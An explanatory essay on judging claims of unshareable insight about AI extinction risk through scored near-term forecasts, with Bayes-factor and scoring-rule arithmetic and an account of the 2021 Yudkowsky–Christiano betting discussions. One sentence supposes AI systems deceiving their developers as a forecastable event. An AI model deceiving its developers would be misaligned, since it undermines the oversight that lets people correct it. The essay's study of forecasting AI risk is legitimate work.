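# Testing private insight about AI risk through near-term predictions and bets

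## What is a claim of unshareable insight about AI, and why ask for predictions?

Researchers and commentators disagree widely about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent collapse. The concerned think there is a substantial probability that AI will cause one this century, while the sceptics think the probability is very low. Both argue mainly about superhuman AI, defined as AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, so neither group can settle the disagreement by examining one.

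Most of the dispute proceeds by ordinary argument, but some people on each side say they also rely on private insight, an understanding they cannot, or cannot yet, put into an argument that others can check. Listeners then have little to judge except the speaker's confidence. One suggestion is to ask such people for near-term predictions, which anyone can check within a few years, before superhuman AI exists. If the insight is real, it ought to make those predictions more accurate.

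### A debate in 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued since the 2000s that AI could destroy humanity, debated the question in 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher whose views were much less settled. In the chat transcript they published, they keep returning to an idea that Yudkowsky called consequentialism. Roughly, a mind that can solve hard new problems does so by finding sequences of events that lead to some outcome, and an AI that does this well enough is very dangerous. Ngo could follow what Yudkowsky wrote, but even after several hours of chat he did not find the idea nearly as compelling as Yudkowsky did.

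Yudkowsky's explanation was that the typical member of effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, had "no experience with discovering unexpected order". In his view, such people had never correctly applied a simple generalization to cases where it did not obviously apply. When he found the same structure in case after case, they took him for someone who blames capitalism for every problem. He wrote that his own knowledge came largely from working with such generalizations, so "trying to convey the real source of the knowledge feels doomed".

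Readers of the transcript asked why anyone should take Yudkowsky's word for it. The transcript gives grounds for both trust and doubt. He had worried about powerful AI long before most people did. But he conceded that in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had concentrated on AI that improves itself and had missed that AI could advance quickly simply by using far more computing power. He maintained that his argument about self-improving AI was still correct, and that other things had happened first.

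The same predicament arises in philosophy. *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the philosopher Peter van Inwagen on his disagreements with David Lewis, a colleague who understood every argument van Inwagen could offer and still rejected the conclusions. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some insight that Lewis lacked and that he did not know how to communicate. No future event will settle their disagreement about free will, but events may well show who was right about AI, which makes a test conceivable.

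### Why an insight stays private

Some insights are tacit, meaning that the person responds to real signs without being able to name them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. Researchers questioned them closely about particular incidents, identified a set of cues, and turned these into a training programme. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A tacit insight may therefore become shareable later, if someone helps the person identify the signs behind it.

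Others take long training to see. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters remember 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and a strong player needs about a decade to learn them. Yudkowsky's complaint is mostly about this kind of insight. He told Ngo that grasping utility as he understood it would require "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". His one guess at such an exercise was to take an agent whose choices violate the standard theory of rational choice, work out how to drain money from it, and do this a few dozen times. An outsider would have difficulty telling whether a long course of exercises had taught someone to see what is there or to see it everywhere out of habit. Ngo wrote afterwards that he did not know whether Yudkowsky understood the details better or merely had different intuitions about how far to trust such abstractions.

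An insight can also stay private because its owner withholds it. Yudkowsky advised anyone with real information about how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) to tell only a few carefully chosen people, since publicity might bring the danger closer. Someone keeping such a secret could explain the argument but chooses not to, and a forecast precise enough to prove the secret might also reveal it. Asking for predictions makes most sense when the insight is tacit or takes long training to grasp, because then the person wants to share it but can't.

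People who doubt that today's systems are anywhere near general intelligence make similar appeals. Some say that language models lack a kind of understanding that the skeptics themselves grasp only loosely, and that no single clever output would change their minds.

### Yudkowsky's reluctance to give numbers

A person who cannot explain a belief can still give a probability for it, but Yudkowsky has often preferred not to. When Ngo asked him how likely it was that some unforeseen development would save humanity, Yudkowsky answered that he did not find numbers especially helpful there and would probably not publish one if he had it. When pressed on whether the probability was more or less than 10%, he said it was less.

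Yudkowsky gave a fuller reason later in 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay attacking a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, partly by comparing the computation that machines and brains use. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He wrote that he had avoided turning his intuitions about dates into probabilities for fear that "my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". He also worried about how such dates affect people's mental health. He admitted, though, that his behaviour seemed to imply a median date well before 2050.

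The worry about numbers has some basis. Kahneman and Klein describe anchoring, in which a figure that someone has merely been asked to consider pulls later estimates toward it. People first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 give much higher estimates than people first asked about $30,000, and they confidently deny that the figure influenced them. A forecaster who keeps saying "2050" could anchor himself in the same way. This is a reason to be careful about how one arrives at a number, but it does little to show that an intuition is better left without one. If forecasters give no numbers, other people cannot tell a good intuition from a bad one.

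In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Alexander looked back at Cotra's forecast and found that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He also found that the assumptions contemporaries had challenged in the report had mostly held up. Yudkowsky, one of those challengers, had thought the dates too late, and he looks right about that. It is hard to say how much credit he should get, because he put few numbers on the view. Besides his admission about 2050, he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though "not totally seriously", as Alexander put it in *Biological Anchors*.

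He does not reject the demand for predictions in general, either. In the same essay he tells forecasters who claim to know when AGI will arrive that they should have "nearer-term bold predictions" to offer. He thinks he is exempt because he claims no special knowledge of timing, and one can foresee a pandemic some day without being able to say that it will start in November 2019. This seems fair for dates, but it leaves open what his confidence about the outcome should lead him to expect in the meantime.

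### How a novice can judge an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a listener who lacks the knowledge to judge a subject can have good reason to trust one apparent expert over a rival. He considered the rivals' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

Most of these help little with private insight about AI. The argument can't be fully assessed, because its decisive part is by definition the part that can't be shared. Goldman points out that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems when many people took their opinion from the same source, and many of both the concerned and the sceptics learned the subject from a few prominent figures. Each camp can also find reasons to suspect the other's motives. That leaves track records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence.

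Goldman argues that a novice can check a record in a field he does not understand, because a statement that only experts can judge now may be one that anyone can judge later. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, but on the day anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to tell. If someone repeatedly makes such statements and they repeatedly turn out true, the novice can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is.

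Luck is a poor explanation for a correct answer when there are very many possible answers. Goldman gives the example of engineers who had to find, among indefinitely many sequences of steps, one that would land a spacecraft on the moon.

This check is close to ideal for private insight because it doesn't require the novice to follow the reasoning. Goldman was cautious about how often it would work. A juror who hears two expert witnesses, for example, cannot go and look up their past successes. AI can present a further obstacle. If the claim is that superhuman AI will kill everyone, ordinary people can check it only when the answer comes too late to help them. The novice therefore needs other claims that follow from the same understanding and can be checked sooner.

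### When intuition deserves trust

Goldman's test is based on results, whereas Kahneman and Klein asked how a person could acquire a reliable intuition. Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of fire commanders and other experienced professionals, while Kahneman had studied the errors of people who trusted their hunches. They agreed that reliable intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had a real opportunity to learn them through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

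Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well, but in their judgement long-range political forecasting does not. They cite a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did.

Confidence cannot replace either condition. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he still felt certain. So Yudkowsky's sense that he can see at a glance why a plan for safe AI will fail is weak evidence on its own, as is a sceptic's sense that the fear is absurd.

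Some parts of AI forecasting meet the two conditions. A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed way of scoring, and testers often publish a new model's results within days of its release. Developers release new models many times a year, and scores have tended to rise along visible trends. Someone who forecasts benchmark results can therefore make many predictions, quickly find out which were wrong, and improve. These trends may not last, because models reach near-maximum scores on one test after another and researchers replace those tests with harder ones. Forecasts about how governments will respond to AI, or how it will affect employment, meet the conditions less well because the outcomes take years and people then argue about what caused them.

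Forecasters cannot learn to predict human extinction from experience, because it has never happened and a forecaster who wrongly thought it unlikely would get no chance to improve. Yudkowsky himself told Ngo that general intelligence had "only two major datapoints", natural selection and human beings.

Skill at one of these tasks does not carry over to the others either. Kahneman and Klein use "fractionated expertise" for the common case of a professional who is good at some parts of a job and poor at others. They add that plentiful feedback on short-term judgements can make people overconfident about long-term ones. An excellent record of predicting benchmark results is some evidence that a forecaster understands AI, but weaker evidence that they understand the risk of extinction, whichever camp they belong to.

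A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that Kahneman and Klein are writing about recognizing familiar patterns, whereas Yudkowsky's confidence comes from a theory, just as astronomers can predict the eclipse of 2130 from theory without practice. This seems right, but the astronomers' theory has already predicted many eclipses correctly, and Ngo asked what successful predictions Yudkowsky's theory had made. Yudkowsky answered that such a simple theory mostly predicts things that people already regard as common sense.

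### The proposal

In its simplest form, the proposal is that someone with an insight that others lack should predict something those others do not expect. The prediction has to be unexpected as well as correct. If the concerned and the sceptics all expect next year's models to score higher than this year's, a correct forecast of higher scores does not show which of them understands AI better.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* comes close to meeting the demand for a prediction. Yudkowsky wrote there that he mostly suspected the design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would level off if developers scaled it up to the size of a human brain with the training methods of 2021. He guessed it would behave as GPT-4 would, "but not much better". Cotra's method assumed that more computation could bring such systems to human level, so the two views differed on something observable. Models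 have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but the statement covers only that exact design and those training methods. Developers have changed both, so a defender can say that nobody ever ran the test. Yudkowsky also gave no date and no probability. A stranger can check a prediction only if the forecaster gives both and publishes a rule for deciding the outcome before the event.

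## How much can a scored prediction tell us about the person who made it?

Anyone can score a recorded prediction once its outcome is known, but a good score may come from luck or insight. Statisticians weigh these two explanations with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. In a comparison of two forecasters, one hypothesis is that the first forecaster's probabilities are right, and the other is that the second forecaster's are.

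Suppose Ann gives an event a 60% chance and Bob gives it 40%. If the event happens, the Bayes factor is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1 in Ann's favour. If it doesn't, the factor is 1.5 to 1 in Bob's favour. Multiplying the odds held beforehand by the Bayes factor gives the updated odds (Kass and Raftery, 1995, *Bayes Factors*). A listener who thought Bob twice as likely as Ann to have the right probabilities would start with odds of 1 to 2 and move to 1.5 to 2 if the event happened. If several questions are independent, so that the answer to one gives no hint about the others, their Bayes factors multiply.

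Some people measure a forecaster's credit in bits, where one bit is a Bayes factor of two. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16%, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put it at 8%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano calculated that Yudkowsky would earn one bit if it happened, while he himself would earn only an eighth of a bit if it did not. His share would be so small because both of them expected it not to happen, which makes the Bayes factor for that outcome 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Even a full bit is modest evidence, since Kass and Raftery describe a factor between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention" and call evidence strong only when the factor reaches 20.

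### Two ways of scoring a forecast

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The best possible score is zero. If the event happens, Ann scores ln 0.6, which is −0.51, and Bob scores ln 0.4, which is −0.92. The gap between them, 0.41, is the logarithm of 1.5, their Bayes factor. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that the gap between two forecasters' log scores is always the logarithm of their Bayes factor, so adding up log scores over many questions amounts to multiplying Bayes factors.

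The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, Ann's score is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and Bob's is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36.

Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she really believes. To see why, let p be her real probability and q the one she reports. Her expected log score is

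p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

As she raises q, this changes at the rate p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). The rate is positive while q is below p and negative once q is above it, so the expected score peaks at q = p. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She can do nothing about p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest, at zero, when q = p.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose each forecaster's score in a tournament is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If Ann believes an event is 60% likely and reports 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she reports 100% instead, her expected score rises to 0.6.

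The log and Brier scores differ most when an event happens that someone had almost ruled out. If Ann gave the event 1% and Bob gave it 0.01%, the Bayes factor is 100 to 1 in Ann's favour, but their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998. The log score is the better choice for anyone who thinks the important evidence about AI will come from surprises, though one careless "0.01%" can ruin a long record.

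Even a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters care about the score itself. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, the mathematician MacKay (2025) describes football prediction tournaments in his department at the University of York. A player in second or third place near the end does better to exaggerate, because they need a lucky long shot to win. When MacKay was leading one tournament, he made his last forecasts more cautious than his real estimates. Public argument about AI has a similar problem, since people may remember a bold forecast that came true and forget those that did not.

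Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is a weaker test than either score. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, even with no idea which days will be wet. A forecaster who can predict which days will be wet will do better on both scores.

### How many questions it takes

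Bayes factors from independent questions multiply, so their logarithms add. The average number of questions needed to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1 is therefore ln 20, or 2.996, divided by the average amount each question adds to the logarithm.

Suppose Ann is right, and events of this kind happen 60% of the time. Then 60% of the questions add ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, to her lead, and the other 40% take away the same amount:

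0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081.

Dividing 2.996 by 0.081 gives about 37 questions.

With forecasts of 16% and 8%, suppose that 16% is right. Then 16% of the questions add ln(0.16/0.08), or 0.6931, and the other 84% take away ln(0.92/0.84), or 0.0910:

0.16 × 0.6931 − 0.84 × 0.0910 = 0.0345.

Dividing 2.996 by 0.0345 gives about 87. The same method works for any pair of forecasts.

| Better forecaster, whose figure is right | Rival | Average log gain per question | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
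|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.758 | about 2 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.081 | about 37 |
| 16% | 8% | 0.0345 | about 87 |
| 8% | 16% | 0.0282 | about 106 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.0204 | about 147 |

Halving the gap between two forecasts near 50% roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to tell which forecaster is more accurate. People who strongly disagree can find out quickly who is right, but a ten-point difference may take years to settle. If Ann says 60%, Bob says 40% and the events happen half the time, they are equally wrong, so no number of questions will show that one forecasts better than the other.

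These are averages, and a particular record can easily mislead. If Ann is right to say 60% where Bob says 40%, there is still about an 11% chance that Bob is ahead after 37 questions, and slightly less than an even chance that the evidence for Ann has reached 20 to 1. With 87 questions at 16% against 8%, if 16% is right, about 14 events are expected, and 14 would favour the forecaster who said 16% by 21 to 1. If only ten happened, the record would be almost neutral.

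MacKay reaches a similar result with the Brier score. When the true probability is always 50%, a forecaster who always says 60% has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his department's tournament for the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by 0.002 in average score. He thinks he was probably lucky, because a convincing margin would have been about 0.02. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation study published by the forecasting platform Metaculus, used a range of true probabilities. Over 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat a perfect one about 24% of the time.

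In some subjects, questions come up too rarely for scored predictions to tell us much about a forecaster. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) make this point about US presidential elections, which happen once every four years, in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. AI benchmarks provide questions much more often, though large surprises in AI are also rare.

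### From a good forecaster to a true claim

Even if someone passes this test, a listener still has to decide how much a good prediction record supports that person's claim about superhuman AI. Let H be that claim, for instance that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and let G be the statement that the person's model of AI is good. Someone can understand AI well and still be wrong about where it leads, so G is only weak evidence for H.

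To put made-up but reasonable numbers on this, suppose that G has a probability of 0.7 if H is true and 0.4 if H is false. Suppose also that the person has a 0.6 chance of winning a near-term bet with a good model and a 0.4 chance without one. The probability of a win is then:

- if H is true: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54
- if H is false: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

The win multiplies the odds of G by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, but the odds of H by only 0.54/0.48, or 1.125. A listener who gave H a 10% chance before the bet should now give it about 11%.

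Further wins add only limited support for H. A record that favoured G by 20 to 1 would favour H by about 1.66 to 1. No forecasting record could favour H more strongly than certainty that the model was good, which would favour it by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75 to 1. That would raise the listener's probability for H from 10% to about 16%. Failure could count for slightly more, since certainty that the model was bad would favour not-H by 0.6/0.3, or 2 to 1. The arithmetic is the same if H is a sceptic's claim that superhuman AI will be harmless.

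In *Dwindling Confirmation*, the philosophers Roche and Shogenji prove that this weakening is general. If evidence supports G, and G supports H, the evidence supports H less than it supports G, provided that no link in the chain is a logical certainty and the evidence bears on H only through G. The result holds for all thirteen of the main measures of support that philosophers have proposed. In one of their examples, Smith's report of a miracle makes it somewhat more probable that the miracle happened, and the miracle would make it more probable that God exists, but the report is weaker evidence for God's existence than for the miracle.

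In AI, a predicted event is sometimes evidence about the danger itself, apart from what it shows about the forecaster. For example, if AI systems start to deceive their developers, as someone forecast, listeners may learn about the danger from the deception as well as from the forecaster's success. They would learn the same thing from the deception even if nobody had forecast it. A correct forecast about chip prices gives them much less direct evidence about the danger.

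The 0.4 probability of G when H is false is the easiest number in the calculation to dispute. Someone who trusts Yudkowsky might say that his forecasts and his belief in catastrophe come from one theory, so he would be unlikely to have a good model and be wrong about H. If the probability were 0.05, certainty about G would favour H by 14 to 1, but a single win would still favour H by only about 1.3 to 1. The argument also requires the theory to make distinctive near-term predictions. If, as Yudkowsky told Ngo, it mostly makes common-sense predictions, people without the theory would win such bets about as often as he would, and his wins would be almost no evidence for it.

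### Why real records carry less evidence

The calculations so far assume independent questions, but questions about AI are often closely related. Suppose Ann gives a new model a 60% chance of reaching a target score on each of ten benchmarks, Bob gives it 40%, and it reaches all ten. Each result favors Ann by a factor of 1.5 to 1, and multiplying the ten factors gives 58 to 1. But if all ten results depended only on whether the developer released the model on time, they count as one question, and the right factor is 1.5 to 1. Even a correlation of only 0.2 between outcomes matters. By a standard formula for averages, 37 questions with that correlation count as about 4.5 independent ones.

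Forecasters can also gain by gambling when the answers to their questions are correlated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025, with the presidential election at even odds. The person could pick a winner and base every other forecast on that guess. Half the time the whole set would look very accurate, and it would be much more likely to top a ranking than a careful set. Someone who bases every AI forecast on one guess, such as that larger models will stop improving, can look just as insightful after being right once. Forecasters can reduce the problem by revising their later forecasts as earlier answers arrive, or by saying in advance how one answer would change their later forecasts.

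A forecaster's score also depends on who chooses the questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that two scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open can pick their questions, so they could get a better Brier score just by picking easy ones. The study adjusted for this by comparing each person's score with the average on the same question. This corrects for easy questions, but not for a forecaster who proposes only subjects he has already looked into. If he wins, he has shown that he knows those subjects, but his opponent might have won on a different list.

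A forecasting record is more misleading when people choose which results to count after seeing them. Suppose that on each of sixteen questions, either Ann or Bob gives 60% to the outcome that happens and the other gives it 40%. If each does better on eight questions, the full record favours neither, but Ann's eight wins alone would favour her by about 26 to 1. Choosing which forecaster to admire after the results are in causes the same problem. If 100 people guess at random on five even-odds questions, about three of them will get all five right. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) reports simulations in which the winner of a large tournament is less likely than intuition suggests to be one of the best few forecasters, although the more accurate of two people usually wins a direct comparison. Listeners should therefore name the person they are testing before the results come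 in.

Many forecasts about AI are quick guesses. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky should get twice as much weight as Christiano himself if Yudkowsky won their Olympiad bet. A reader objected that neither man had put much work into the question, and proposed a factor nearer 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. He wrote that the bet was between each of them "thinking for a few hours", whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

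The two-step calculation can account for hurried forecasts. If a hurried forecast reflects the person's model only half the time and is otherwise a coin toss, the chance of a win becomes 0.55 with a good model and 0.45 without one. A win then favours H by 0.52/0.49, or about 1.06 to 1. A listener who had given H a 10% chance would move to about 10.5%.

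## What happened when Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for bets?

In the autumn of 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano spent many hours in online chats and comment threads looking for near-term predictions on which they disagreed. It is the best-documented attempt to find such bets. Both men were already concerned about AI risk and disagreed about how the danger would arrive, so a bet between them could not test whether AI is dangerous. Christiano expected continuous progress, with AI transforming the economy for years before it becomes overwhelming. Yudkowsky expected discontinuous progress, with life going on much as usual until some AI crosses a threshold and people lose control very quickly.

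Christiano had stated his view in measurable terms in a 2018 essay, predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky commented on the essay in September 2021, saying he expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

### An open offer

Christiano offered to bet because a remark of Yudkowsky's had irritated him. Yudkowsky had written that people who believed Christiano's essay were the sort whom recent AI systems had caught off guard. He named GPT-3 and two DeepMind systems, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2. Christiano replied that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had expected. He added that nobody could say who had really been surprised unless both of them stated predictions in advance. He offered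 to bet on any topic Yudkowsky picked in AI, science or technology. He said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts turned out about as good as his own where they disagreed.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano to publish his view of the next five years instead. If Yudkowsky disagreed with any of it, they would have a bet, and if he didn't, Christiano could still earn credit by being right. His example was Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, who had said before GPT-2 and GPT-3 that simply making such models larger would work.

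Christiano doubted that one person's forecasts would show much. His own predictions all seemed boring to him, and if 2 out of 20 events happened, a reader would not know what to conclude without a rival's numbers. He wanted Yudkowsky to give a 20% chance to events that he himself would give 5%. If none of five such events happened, the Bayes factor would be (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4 to 1 in Christiano's favour.

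Christiano also expected to win this way. Someone who thinks surprises are common has to give them more probability, and so should lose a little credit whenever nothing surprising happens. Christiano thought he ought to "collect some epistemic credit every time something looks boring" to him. On this view, Yudkowsky could not point to an occasional surprise and ignore the uneventful months around it.

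### Topics that produced no bet

They tried machine translation first. Yudkowsky asked whether, in 2024, he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a machine. Christiano's middle guess was that software would translate in real time about as well as a fairly good bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He expected the whole business to earn only tens of millions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky also expected low profits, because either competition would drive prices down or Google would give the service away. They disagreed about who would build the best system, but neither gave a probability. Christiano thought it would probably be Google, working in an unsurprising way, while Yudkowsky thought an outsider had more of a chance.

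In another chat Christiano was more specific. He would count it as a significant strike against his view if, within the next year, DeepMind matched the translations of Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams, with a tenth of the computing power. He had guessed that even the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, had reduced the computing power needed by a factor of no more than about four. He then checked the original paper and read its results as a reduction by a factor of about 10 for English to French and 100 for English to German. He admitted that this surprised him and was evidence against his view, though only one data point among many. Yudkowsky expected more improvements of that size, but again gave no probability that one would happen by any given date.

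The two came closer to a bet on romantic chatbots. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely on ordinary roads. But he worried that existing self-driving technology might make $10 billion in some restricted niche, which would meet Christiano's condition without cars driving freely. He also thought chatbots in China might already have passed $1 billion, but neither man knew.

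Christiano gave a one in three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024. If it didn't, he gave a 10% chance that Waymo, Google's sister company, would have spread to about half of the big American cities. Yudkowsky asked the questions but gave no probabilities of his own, so the outcomes could not be evidence for one of them over the other.

They also discussed where AI profits would come from. Christiano expected nearly all of them to come from areas that had earned almost as much in recent years. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by a sudden jump in what chatbots or translators could do, but he doubted that the jump would show up as profit. Each was confident about something the other thought unimportant. Christiano would have been astonished if a company had spent $1 billion on an AI and then earned $100 billion a year from it, but Yudkowsky was not predicting that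 for the next few years.

A deeper obstacle was that both men forecast the near future by extending trends. Cotra, who took part in some of the chats, suggested choosing a set of benchmarks and betting on how many would rise faster than their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the principle but did not think they could agree on terms. He expected any single benchmark to stay on its trend for the next step, partly because developers aim at benchmarks. He expected more breaks from trend across a large set than Christiano did, but he thought they would both look up the past rate of breaks before naming a number. He imagined them arguing over which of them could claim the trend line as his own prediction.

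Yudkowsky thought it would be very difficult to find any event that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25% within five years. By the method used earlier for Ann and Bob, only five or six such events would be enough, on average, to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1.

### Signs of living in one world or the other

Since bets with deadlines were so hard to find, Yudkowsky proposed working backwards. Each would describe events that would make him suspect he was living in the other's world, even if his own view did not rule them out. He named several that he thought likelier on Christiano's view:

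- the world economy doubles in some four-year period before the world ends
- a developer spends $10 trillion on training one AI model
- fairly good but otherwise ordinary programmers earn $10 million a year

He added that spending of more than $50 billion on one model would already feel a little like Christiano's world.

Christiano accepted only part of this list. He did not expect many programmers to earn $10 million. He also thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after humanity had faced the danger from AI, so the lack of such a model before then would not count against him. He was willing to bet on economic growth. Under the terms he sketched, Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close for four years of fast growth to happen first, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano found this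 unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

Yudkowsky saw the same difficulty from his side. These events could show that Christiano was right, but their absence could not show that he was wrong, because he had not said they would happen soon. Yudkowsky wanted an event that would favour himself, and suggested an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He thought an AI might prove it while the economy was still growing normally. Christiano gave one chance in three that an automated proof would come before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. Yudkowsky replied that his figure for a proof before the end of the world was perhaps 65% if powerful AI was still fairly far off and 40% if it was about five years away.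 With their figures closer than Christiano had thought, they did not bet on it.

Yudkowsky conceded one point during the search. In early November he came across EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's earlier program MuZero had trained on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky wrote that if the result held up, it looked like it was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI. But MuZero had reached a higher level of play, so the two figures were not comparable. The essayist Gwern Branwen estimated that MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames to match EfficientZero. Christiano thought that earlier programs had made gains of about fourfold and twofold in successive years, which would make another fourfold gain normal. Yudkowsky agreed that a gain of this size did not challenge Christiano's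 view.

Later that month Christiano claimed the episode as a point in his favor. The improvement had turned out smaller than Yudkowsky first believed, DeepMind had published similar results almost immediately, and it had apparently not cared much about this measure before. Yudkowsky replied, "you win a Bayes point". He blamed part of his mistake on rushing to share exciting news, but agreed that his model had allowed for a large jump where Christiano's had not. He deserves credit for conceding, but it is hard to say how much the episode favors Christiano, because neither man had given a probability beforehand and Yudkowsky had picked the example for looking so dramatic.

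### The Olympiad question

Yudkowsky and Christiano turned only one disagreement into a scoreable prediction, and it was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants try six problems, and those who solve five usually win gold. Christiano had suggested theorem proving as a subject because it can show what large models are capable of without an investment of billions. Yudkowsky thought he might be more optimistic about it than Christiano. He said he would "not be surprised at all" if AI made shocking advances in theorem proving in 2023 and won gold at the Olympiad in 2024.

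Christiano first put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%. After a little more thought, he said perhaps 2%, and less than 4% by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky then gave at least 16% for 2025, double the figure a commenter had just quoted from Metaculus. He said he would have to look into it before saying how much higher he might go.

Yudkowsky also objected to the way sceptics often use such forecasts. He argued that people who keep saying something will not happen within five years will be right most of the time, because any milestone is first reached only once. If they are still saying so two years before it happens, he argued, they have given no useful warning. He asked whether Christiano would answer the question again at the end of 2022 and every year after. Christiano said his confidence would fall as AI systems got closer to gold.

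Christiano then studied some recent Olympiads and found that he had underestimated how often four solved problems were enough for gold. In some years, such as 2015, several problems suited a machine. An AI would also have four chances, from 2022 to 2025, to get a contest that was easy for it. He therefore raised his probability of gold in any of those years to 8%. He kept 4% for a narrower event, an AI solving the hardest problem on one of the papers, and wrote a rule for deciding which problem was hardest.

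In early 2022 Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He and Yudkowsky staked credit rather than money. They also dropped an existing public challenge's requirement that the winning AI be open source, because both were forecasting what AI could do, not what companies would release. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit if he won, and advised him to publicly raise his stated probability beforehand if so. Yudkowsky left it at 16%, though at 32% he would have gained two bits if an AI won gold and lost 0.44 of a bit if none did.

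That left Yudkowsky with one bit to gain and Christiano with about an eighth of a bit. Before arriving at these figures Christiano had worked through another case, in which he gave 4% and Yudkowsky 12% to each of eight events. He calculated that he would gain a factor of two if none of them happened, and that Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.5 if one did. The exact figures, if the eight events are independent, are these:

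| Outcome | Chance if Yudkowsky's figure is right | Chance if Christiano's figure is right | Bayes factor | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad: gold | 16% | 8% | 2.0 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| Olympiad: no gold | 84% | 92% | 1.1 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |
| Eight bets: none happens | 36% | 72% | 2.0 | 1 bit to Christiano |
| Eight bets: one happens | 39% | 24% | 1.6 | 0.7 bits to Yudkowsky |
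| Eight bets: two happen | 19% | 4% | 5.3 | 2.4 bits to Yudkowsky |

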